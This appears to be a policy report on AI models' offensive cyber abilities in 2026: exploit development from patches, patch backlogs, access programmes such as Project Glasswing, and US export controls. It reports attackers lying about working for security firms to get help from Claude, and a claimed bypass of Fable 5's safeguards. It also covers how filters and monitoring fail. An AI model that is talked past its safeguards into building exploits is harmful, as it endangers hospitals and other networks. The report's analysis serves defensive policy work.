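Suppose researchers report 1,000 software flaws a month, software makers fix 300 of them, and a hospital's staff have time to install 100 fixes. A model that doubles the number of reports doesn't help the hospital, except perhaps by helping staff choose the 100 most urgent fixes. If the model also doubles the number of fixes, the hospital has more fixes waiting to be installed. An attacker may need only one flaw that remains unfixed on the hospital's machines.

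### How soon a fix becomes an exploit

Publishing a fix has always helped attackers too, because anyone can compare the old program with the new one to see what changed. Turning that change into an exploit used to take scarce experts days or weeks, which gave customers time to install the fix. In a study for Anthropic, *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how much of that time is left.

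They gave Claude models 18 recent fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine, with safeguards off. Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight of the flaws, the first in just under an hour and all eight in about twelve hours. Claude Opus 4.8 built two, and no other model built more than one. As in Anthropic's April tests, the exploits ran against the engine alone, so an attacker would have needed more than these exploits to take over a Firefox user's computer.

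Windows is harder because Microsoft does not publish its source code. Mythos Preview still produced eight exploits from 21 patches to the Windows kernel. Each exploit gives an ordinary user complete control of the machine. The eight cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each, and no other model completed one. These flaws only help someone who already has access to the machine, so an attacker would use them partway through an attack chain.

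Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to lead to an exploit, and companies use such ratings to decide which fixes can wait. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for one that Microsoft had rated "unlikely".

Attackers used to need much longer. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit. A public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a serious flaw from 2023, took about two weeks. They also mention WannaCry, a malicious program that spread around the world in 2017, and did so 59 days after Microsoft released a fix. That example is weaker because WannaCry's makers reused an exploit stolen from the US National Security Agency and leaked about a month earlier. The older figures also come from real attackers, who may have had other priorities, while Anthropic's come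 from a laboratory. Even if an exploit is ready within hours, an attack may take longer, because attackers still have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

Even so, once a fix is published, organisations now have little time to install it before attackers can exploit the flaw it repairs. If attackers have an exploit *e* days after the fix appears, and an organisation installs the fix after *i* days, the organisation is open to that exploit for *i* − *e* days, or not at all if *e* is larger.

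| When the organisation installs the fix | Time at risk if the exploit takes 30 days | Time at risk if the exploit takes 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| After 6 hours | None | None |
| After 11 days | None | 10.5 days |
| After 90 days | 60 days | 89.5 days |

Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for keeping companies' computers up to date, waits roughly eleven days before it forces a restart, which is quick by the usual standards. Faster exploit development therefore makes the biggest difference to fairly careful organisations, which used to finish patching before an exploit appeared and no longer do. The slowest organisations were already at risk for months.

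Fixes for open-source software can become public before users can install them, which gives attackers time to exploit the flaws. Mozilla's fixes appeared in Firefox's public code a median of 19 days before the release that contained them, though the company has since moved its small releases from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. Developers also sometimes repair a flaw in a project's main code but not in a version people use. In Bressers (2026), *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, the researcher Roi Nisimi describes looking for these gaps, which were once very hard to find and are now easy. Developers traditionally keep quiet about a flaw until its fix is ready, but Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can build an exploit from clues that leak out before then, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026).

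### What defenders have found

Defenders have used the same models to search their own software for vulnerabilities. To gauge what Project Glasswing's partners had achieved, Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities recorded for 21 organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Publication lags behind discovery, so Epoch AI expected further increases.

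Better models may explain only part of the rise, because spending on the search for flaws grew at the same time through Project Glasswing and a similar OpenAI effort called Daybreak. Customers benefit from the repairs either way. But if the extra spending was the main cause, an attacker with an older model and a large enough budget could have found many of the same flaws, and keeping the newest model away from attackers protects less than it seems to.

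The rise extends well beyond those 21 organisations. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of vulnerabilities published in 2026 had passed 100,000 by 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. In July Microsoft fixed a record 622 in one monthly update. Attackers might otherwise have found many of these flaws first and used them in secret, but somebody has to install the fixes.

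### The backlog

Anthropic wrote in May that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch them. On 22 May its public dashboard, quoted by Openwall (2026), listed 1,596 flaws disclosed to 281 open-source projects, of which 97 had a patch. Of the 530 most serious, 75 had a patch, according to an article reposted on longform.social. That is 14% of the most serious flaws and about 2% of the rest, so maintainers were apparently patching the most serious ones first. Many of the reports were also only weeks old. But several maintainers, who are often volunteers, told Anthropic they were badly short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

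By November the backlog looked far worse. VulnCheck, a security company that tracks which flaws attackers use, counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger, with only 217 marked as fixed (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

The repair rate of 217 in 37,966, or 0.6%, is misleadingly low because nobody can repair a flaw they have not heard about. In September, VulnCheck noted that Anthropic had reported less than 10% of its findings to maintainers. The ledger then held about 26,000 findings, so maintainers had received at most about 2,600. They had fixed 202 of these according to the ledger and 421 according to Anthropic's dashboard, so the repair rate was at least 8% or 16%, depending on the count. Both rates are still low, and the disagreement between the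 counts makes them harder to trust. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, had already complained in June that the data looked odd and that Anthropic would not release the details.

*Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares VulnCheck's criticism with Anthropic's figures and concludes that part of the criticism rests on a misreading. The ledger covers only open-source software, so when Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own products and quietly fixes it, the fix does not appear. The public numbers are therefore mainly evidence about volunteers, and very weak evidence about the companies with the most staff and money.

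Some of the findings also waste maintainers' time. Anthropic says 94.2% are genuine flaws, but curl's maintainers, whose code is unusually clean, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. The ledger lists another 1,654 findings as duplicates. When two researchers independently find the same flaw, an attacker with a similar model could probably find it too, so leaving it unfixed is riskier than it used to be.

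Models could shorten the queue by writing the fixes. So far they do this unreliably, as security researcher Keith Hoodlet explained in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026), an interview about a study of AI-written patches. A patch that doesn't work can be worse than none, because publishing it draws attention to a flaw that is still open.

Installing fixes in a hurry also causes problems. Hendrix and Faler report that Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency had outages within about a week in November, and that the rush to patch may have caused them. If so, these organisations were right to worry about updating too fast, and other companies will probably test each update for longer as a result.

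### Proving that flaws are absent

Defenders who rely on patching have to race attackers for as long as there are new vulnerabilities to find. Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, can end that race for some software. Testing tries only a sample of inputs, because even a ten-byte input has 2^80 possible values, too many to try, but a proof covers them all. An AI model can make mistakes when writing the proof, but a separate program checks each step and rejects the proof if a step does not follow.

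Such proofs used to take years of expert work. The one for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. In October Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a project with Theorem, a verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. Claude sometimes had to fix flaws first, including some that had gone unnoticed for years.

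EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that code in 123 libraries would not crash or misuse memory when data arrived through 239 particular entry points, about two per library. This is a narrower guarantee than full security. The proofs assume inputs under 64 megabytes and a simplified model of Linux on RISC-V, a type of processor that few office computers use. They concern compiled code, so they don't automatically apply to the versions of these libraries that run on other processors.

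A program can also do the wrong thing without crashing. The architects' booking page does this when it shows a stranger the staff page, so a proof of this kind would not rule out the flaw. Someone would have to think of the rule "visitors never see staff pages", state it precisely, and prove that the program follows it.

Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* nevertheless argues that AI could make proofs easy enough to produce that they replace the race to patch. Galois works in verification, so it has an interest in this conclusion. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, from the newsletter astrangeattractor, is more cautious. It favours verifying widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, and using other measures where organisations need results sooner. Xiao and colleagues recommend one of those measures, rewriting important components in programming languages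 that prevent most memory errors. Like a proof, this removes a whole class of flaws, however good the attacker's model becomes.

### What the security agencies say

In June the heads of the cyber security agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, an intelligence alliance known as the Five Eyes, warned that AI would transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months", they wrote in the Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They asked organisations to do five things:

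- disconnect systems that do not need outside access
- install fixes faster
- deal with equipment that no longer gets updates
- limit who can log in to important systems
- rehearse their response to a break-in

The statement contains no data, so outsiders cannot judge how the agencies arrived at "months". The advice would be sound even if the agencies were wrong about the timing, and they acknowledge that none of it is new.

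Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) went further on 1 December, after both Astra models had solved Zero Energy. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) asks organisations to patch internet-connected systems "within hours (rather than days)". It says they should take offline any such system they cannot patch, scan or monitor, and until then assume that someone may already have broken into it. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those without basic protections. It adds that such attacks would probably be detectable.

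The agency's officials have given two different answers about who gains. In September Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, argued that attackers can use AI more freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker's software can detect at once whether an exploit worked, and a failed attempt usually does the attacker little harm. Defenders have no such clear sign of success, and they work on systems that people are using. A bad firewall rule can stop a business as thoroughly as an intruder can, so a person has to approve each change and take responsibility for it.

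However, the NCSC's annual report in November expected defenders to keep the "structural advantage", according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026). Defenders own the network and can put sensors anywhere in it, change it, and decide what counts as normal behaviour. The report added that they would need investment and discipline to benefit. The two views are compatible if Chismon is describing the present and the annual report covers what defenders could achieve.

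Neither official view is yet supported by a surge in damage. Up to November, experts had not seen attacks rise in line with the number of flaws, and VulnCheck knew of attackers using only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. That counts against the idea that attackers already have the advantage, though unreported attacks could change that conclusion. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, expects the rise to come within months.

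### Who can keep up

In the short run, better models probably help attackers more than defenders who install fixes slowly. An exploit now takes hours to develop, while installing a fix still depends on staff, testing and a convenient time to restart. In the longer run, software makers have an advantage over attackers because they can run the best available model on their code before releasing it. Once they have fixed every flaw that model can find, an attacker with the same model has little left to exploit. Software makers still have to keep searching, because a better model may find more flaws and new code introduces new ones.

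How soon an organisation reaches that better position depends heavily on money. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. Most hospitals could not afford anything similar, and extra staff would not help with some of their machines. Medical devices and industrial control systems often run software that only the manufacturer can change, or can be taken offline only during a few fixed maintenance periods. A pump controller may stay in service for decades. If the manufacturer no longer writes fixes, the owner gains almost nothing from a model that finds flaws in the controller, while an attacker can use the same flaws year after year. Disconnecting the controller from the internet, as New Zealand's agency also recommends, is a more realistic defence than patching it, though it does not stop an intruder who is already inside the network.

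Britain plans to help organisations that cannot defend themselves at this speed. It has allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of AI agents that will start by detecting and blocking attacks. Chismon says that agents are not yet safe enough to take defensive action on their own, so for now Cyber Shield may produce more warnings for people who don't have time to read them.

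An easier remedy for small firms is to use automatic updates or have someone else run the software. If the company that sold the architects their booking page hosted it, that company could install the fix for several thousand customers in one afternoon, and the architects wouldn't have to wait for their computer person to return from holiday.

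## Who should get access to a model with dangerous capabilities?

Software makers can get ahead of attackers only if they use the best models first, which depends largely on the companies that build them. These companies can sell a model to anyone, check the identity of people who want it for sensitive work, give it to chosen defenders first, or keep it for their own staff. Anthropic and OpenAI used all four approaches in 2026.

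### From open sale to internal use

Selling access openly relies on safeguards, and OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes several layers of them. OpenAI trained the model to refuse forbidden requests, and a separate filter checks answers as the model writes them. If the filter flags a possible serious violation, it can pause the answer while a larger model reviews the conversation. A flagged request can also lead OpenAI to review the customer's other conversations, because a pattern of requests may reveal an attacker when no single request does.

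The main drawback of filters is that they hinder honest security staff, since a request to test one's own booking page looks much like a request to break into someone else's. Anthropic expected Fable 5's filters to divert some legitimate security work at launch, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Filters can also fail. Within days of that launch, a US company reportedly told officials that researchers had found a way around the guardrails on Anthropic's models, and an export directive followed, according to law firm Mayer Brown's client note *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

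Identity checks let a developer relax the filters for people who can show a good reason. The attackers of 2025 told Claude that they worked for security companies, and a check would have required them to prove it. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* is open to customers on any paid plan, and those it accepts get fewer refusals. Accepted customers give up some privacy. An earlier version of the programme's rules required them to let Anthropic retain their data, so a company that normally forbids this had to set up a separate workspace. A security team's retained requests might describe unfixed holes in its own network.

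Releasing a model to vetted defenders first gives them time to repair their software before the public can use it. But everyone else has to wait, and each organisation given access is another potential source of leaks. In April Anthropic investigated reports that a small group had gained access to Mythos through an outside vendor, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Briefing Governments on Cybersecurity Capabilities*. If each partner had a 1% chance of such a leak in a year, the chance of at least one would be about 39% with 50 partners and 87% with 200. The developer can shut off a leaked account, which it couldn't do with a stolen copy of the model.

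Keeping a model inside the company prevents customers from misusing it, but defenders can't use it either, so it helps them only with the vulnerabilities the developer chooses to look for. It also doesn't prevent accidents. OpenAI had not released the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

In August Anthropic added an option between public sale and vetted access. Customers on its business plans can have Mythos 5 scan their code and receive a list of flaws with suggested patches, but they cannot give the model other instructions (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Security companies can build similar tools. Limiting instructions this way makes it much harder to ask for an exploit. However, an attacker could still use a list of flaws in someone else's code, so the arrangement depends on Anthropic and its partners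 noticing abuse.

### Project Glasswing and OpenAI's programmes

Project Glasswing began as the third arrangement, release to chosen defenders. Besides the usage credits, Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised a public report within 90 days. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, four to five times what OpenAI later charged for GPT-5.6 Sol. At first, Anthropic did not let partners share what they learned about threats with others who might have the same flaws. It changed that rule on 18 May, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026).

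On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare providers. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools, but that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards good enough for general release. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public. It had evidently decided that the filters were good enough if they blocked a wide range of security work, including some legitimate work.

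In October Anthropic expanded its verification programme to three levels of access and moved Glasswing's members into one of them. This turned an emergency measure for about fifty organisations into a regular service that security teams could apply to join.

OpenAI started with a wider group, releasing GPT-5.4-Cyber in April through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial ones, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, said the approach would give access to organisations such as local water utilities. OpenAI was probably taking a smaller risk, since the ordinary GPT-5.4 had exploited about a third as many flaws as Mythos Preview in ExploitGym.

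### When the government asks

On the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the government a role in these decisions. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' cyber abilities to decide which are "covered". A developer can then choose to give the government access to a covered model up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and to select those partners together with the government. The order says none of this authorises compulsory licensing.

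An earlier draft had allowed the government 90 days, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Thirty days is enough to run a model through Zero Energy many times. It would be too short for a laboratory trial like the eight-week one by Hong and colleagues, but the order's test concerns only cyber abilities, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not be covered.

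Officials had until 1 August to design this framework, but in late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it was starting with a small group at the government's request and had told the government which partners were taking part. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that there would be 20 partners and that the government was approving access customer by customer.

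OpenAI agreed reluctantly, objecting to making the arrangement the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others who need them. OpenAI had also rated Sol below the Critical threshold. The model had found flaws and some building blocks of an exploit in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, but had not completed a full attack on its own. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI described its arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. It was legally voluntary, but OpenAI had a strong reason to agree because the export directive had forced Anthropic to take its top models offline two weeks earlier.

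### Anthropic's pause

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause is to last until the company's filters against misuse improve. It applies to new models, so it does not by itself remove Fable 5.2, which went on sale three weeks earlier.

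According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei announced two other measures at the same time. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. The 14-day wait limits the company's own staff, whom the other access rules mostly do not restrict.

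A pause by one company protects the public only from that company's new models. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI rates Critical for cybersecurity, had been available to ChatGPT subscribers since 17 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a careful company also changes what its rivals do, because skilled people prefer to work there and competitors then copy its practices. Anthropic decided to give outside evaluators access similar to its employees', and Amodei points out that a White House accord has advocated similar steps. That is some evidence of influence, though a rival would give up far more by copying a pause than by admitting a few evaluators.

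### A head start for defenders

Anthropic argues for staged access on the grounds that better models will eventually help defenders more, but attackers could gain first if developers release them carelessly. Carlini and colleagues compare the situation with the arrival of fuzzers, tools that feed a program large numbers of random inputs to see whether it breaks. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now an essential part of defence. The comparison supports long-run optimism more than staged access, since some of the most important fuzzers were free for anyone to use. However, unlike fuzzers, which only find flaws, Mythos Preview can also build the exploits.

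The value of a head start depends on its length and on how much defenders repair in that time. Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have comparable models in six to twelve months. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using about a third as many output tokens. OpenAI was only one of the many companies Anthropic expected to catch up, but Glasswing's partners had had sole access to a model of that quality for less than three months. They found thousands of serious flaws in that period, but by late May open-source maintainers had patched only a small share of those reported to them. The head start was therefore probably worth most to large companies that could fix their own products quickly, and much less to volunteers.

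### Saxe's case for monitored access

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that restrictive policies make people less safe. He would make the strongest cyber abilities widely available in models that developers host, and rely on those developers to detect abuse and respond quickly.

One of Saxe's reasons is that attackers have other tools. A skilled team can already break into almost any organisation with traditional methods, and open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove, are only a few months behind the best. Most known attacks support the first point, since they relied on ordinary weaknesses and didn't need a Mythos model. But a few months can matter a great deal when abilities rise suddenly, because attackers using an older model may be unable to do something that the newest one does reliably. GPT-6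 Astra, for example, came out about ten weeks after the preview of GPT-5.6 Sol and could reliably solve Zero Energy, while Sol could not.

Saxe also argues that defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack. This is a good argument for giving software makers access, because they can check their code before anyone else sees it. It applies less well to a hospital that can install only 100 fixes a month, because the hospital gains little from the number of defenders elsewhere. Saxe's list of urgent repairs includes missing two-factor authentication, exposed administrator pages and software with publicly known flaws. Defenders can fix all of these without the most powerful model, so they lose less by waiting for it than Saxe suggests.

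The remaining argument is that monitored access is safer than exclusion. Saxe expects attackers to avoid models where dedicated teams watch for them and can block them. But many attackers have used such models anyway, including Chinese state-sponsored spies, criminals and a suspected Russian state group, who all used Claude. Several of them stole large amounts of data before Anthropic stopped them. Monitoring alone is therefore too slow for abilities that do serious harm in a few hours.

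Monitoring users, unlike excluding them, lets developers learn what attackers are doing. Much of the public knowledge about AI-assisted attacks comes from developers' own records, but attackers who run open-weight models themselves leave no such records.

Saxe wrote in July that the crisis predicted by supporters of restriction had not arrived. By November, experts still saw no surge in attacks to match the number of new flaws. But the strongest models were restricted for much of that time, so the lack of a surge is weak evidence either that the restrictions worked or that they were unnecessary.

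The two sides are closer than Saxe's title suggests. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell hosted, monitored models to the public, and both want to give vetted defenders fewer refusals. They differ from Saxe mainly on whether unvetted users should get the sensitive abilities. For a model that has just made a large jump, the evidence favours a short period of restricted access followed by a wider, monitored release. The case for restriction weakens each month, as rivals catch up and the defenders most able to use the head start finish their repairs.

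### Who is left out, and who chooses

All eleven organisations that joined Anthropic as launch partners are based in the United States. The June expansion reportedly gave access to NATO and the European Union's cyber security agency, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). But Anthropic thinks "hundreds of thousands" of users will need such tools, and if that means 200,000, the roughly 200 partners are about one in a thousand of them.

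Anthropic responds that most of the new partners provide critical infrastructure to many countries besides their own. A clinic in Kenya that runs Windows benefits when Microsoft repairs a flaw, even though nobody in Kenya had access to the model. This is a fair defence of starting with widely used software, but that approach does not help a health records system that a local company wrote for one country's clinics. The architects' booking page would also fail Anthropic's test, because its maker has several thousand customers and an attack on it would affect far fewer than 100 million people.

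Access is also a commercial advantage. The launch partners included two large security companies, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, while smaller competitors had to sell their products without testing them on the same model. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

| Programme in 2026 | Who got access | Who chose |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, April | About 50 organisations | Anthropic |
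| Trusted Access for Cyber, April | Defenders who passed vetting | OpenAI |
| Project Glasswing, June | About 150 more | Anthropic, after working with the US government and others |
| GPT-5.6 preview, June | About 20 organisations | OpenAI, with the US government's approval |
| Cyber Verification Program, October | Paying customers who qualified | Anthropic |

Government involvement doesn't automatically make the choice fairer. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI did not disclose who the 20 or so organisations were, or what kinds they were, so outsiders could not tell whether officials had picked those that most needed protection or those with the best connections in Washington. The executive order tells officials and developers to choose partners that would promote secure innovation and strengthen critical infrastructure, but it does not require them to publish names, and it gives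 excluded companies no way to appeal. The decision also affects hospitals and power stations in other countries, which have no say in it.

Anthropic has suggested that an independent body of companies and governments might be best placed to run work like Glasswing in the medium term. Such a body could publish its criteria for access and hear complaints, though it would probably choose recipients more slowly than a company can. The executive order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Most of these small organisations would benefit more from a finished patch or a hosted service than from direct access to a model that nobody on their staff has time to use.

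### When the tests are late

A developer will restrict a model only if someone notices the danger before release. Mythos Preview did so well on Anthropic's existing tests that most of them could no longer measure its abilities. Researchers recognised what it could do partly by having it look for unknown flaws in real programs. A company that had relied on the old tests would have known that the model was capable, but not that its capabilities justified restricting it.

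Outside testers have even less evidence to work with. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside testers often get only days with a new model and usually cannot examine its internal workings. AISI and another tester had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Short tests with limited access can miss dangerous abilities because testers have no time to repair a faulty test or design a new one.

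Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers give testers deeper access when a model's abilities have jumped. That is sensible, but a developer may not know about the jump until the testers have had that access. It would be safer to base the decision on earlier signs, such as a much larger training run or a benchmark that the model has suddenly saturated.

Test results may reach the public late even when testing finishes before a model's launch. AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra four days before the launch but published the results two weeks after it. OpenAI already rated the model Critical, so it was not surprised, but network owners could not learn until then how well the model had done on AISI's hardest cyber range.

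When test results are uncertain, starting with a small group and widening it is easier than taking a model away from people who already use it. But if one release in ten turns out to be a dangerous jump in capability, and a developer delays wider access to all ten by 30 days each, customers wait a total of 300 days for 30 days of protection. That might be worthwhile if the delay prevents attacks on hospitals, but not if defenders do nothing with the time.

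### Who could block a release

So far developers have mostly decided for themselves who gets access, while the government has made requests or, in Anthropic's case, used export law. In June Amodei called for binding rules under which the release of a model that failed high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

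*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals before Congress in December that would let the government block dangerous models, with a new regulator in the Commerce Department running the tests. None is law. They differ mainly in when the government could act. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get the regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect make the Trump administration's current practice official, even though the June order disclaims compulsory licensing.

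Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. It would let the government block a dangerous model but, unlike MONITOR, would not generally require approval. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would provide "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that "pose a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months, whereas about seven months separated Mythos Preview from GPT-6.2 Astra.

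Under MONITOR, a developer has to wait until the regulator is satisfied, whereas under an emergency power the government has to show that something is wrong. Either approach could fail if capabilities jump suddenly. A regulator with outdated tests may approve a dangerous model, and the government cannot use an emergency power until someone discovers the danger, perhaps after millions of people have started using the model. A late order can still shut down a model that runs on its developer's computers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. For open-weight models, only a decision before release would be of much use.

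## Can export controls contain an AI capability?

In June 2026 the US government shut down two models that were already on sale. Congress had passed no law for this, so the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on which goods and knowledge companies may send abroad. These rules were written for things that visibly cross a border, such as machines and blueprints. When a customer in Toronto uses a model in an American data centre, only the question and the answer cross the border.

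### Four things a government can control

The United States began its AI export controls with hardware, and since October 2022 it has restricted sales to China of the most advanced chips and the equipment for making them. These controls limit how many large models a Chinese company can train and how many customers it can serve, but they take years to have an effect and do not contain a model that already exists. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that gaps in enforcement, a fast-growing grey market and more efficient algorithms have already weakened the controls.

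A company that cannot buy chips can still rent them. If a data centre in Malaysia owns the hardware, a company in Shanghai can train a model there without importing anything. Controls on the remote use of chips are meant to close this gap by restricting what data centres may offer such customers.

A government can also control a model's weights, or trained parameters. In January 2025 the Biden administration placed export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration abandoned that rule in May, before its main obligations took effect, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. A control on weights can stop a developer from sending its model to a foreign data centre. It also affects foreign employees who handle the files, but not ordinary customers, who never receive the weights.

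Controlling the use of a model over the internet is the only one of these controls that can quickly take a dangerous ability away from people who already have it, as long as the model runs on computers that the developer or its partners control. The United States had never tried it before June 2026.

### Eighteen days without Fable

On Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were released, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 pm. He forbade the company to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report. The ban covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those working in the United States, some of whom were Anthropic staff. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer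 Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not quickly tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone and left its older ones running.

Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models (Reuters, in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). The immediate cause was a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the two sides disagree about how serious it was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's account, which came from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a bypass that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

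Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet make safeguards that cannot be bypassed, so recalling every model with a narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases.

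Outsiders can't settle this without the demonstration. Finding minor flaws in one program does not prove that the same method would fail on serious ones. But Anthropic said that no tester had found a bypass that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities, and only a broad bypass would have given the public something close to Mythos. S&P Global reported that in July Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary responsible for export controls, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked who had done it, Kessler pointed to CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI models. Tech Policy Press mentions another possible motive for the order, though it rests on a single source. Officials may have feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and would try to copy it.

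Earlier in the year the administration had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. This difference in treatment looks like retaliation, but it would also make sense if officials had seen a bypass only for Fable.

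On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, and gave Anthropic's foreign staff the same exemption, according to Mayer Brown. These partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The stronger model therefore returned first, to vetted users, while Fable 5, the public version, stayed unavailable. A planned staged release would have gone roughly the same way.

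On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and deal with security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Congress never enacted these lasting obligations. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

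### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. The letter takes effect immediately, whereas changing export rules usually involves publishing a proposal and inviting comments. The bureau had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The legal dispute is mostly about whether Anthropic was exporting anything.

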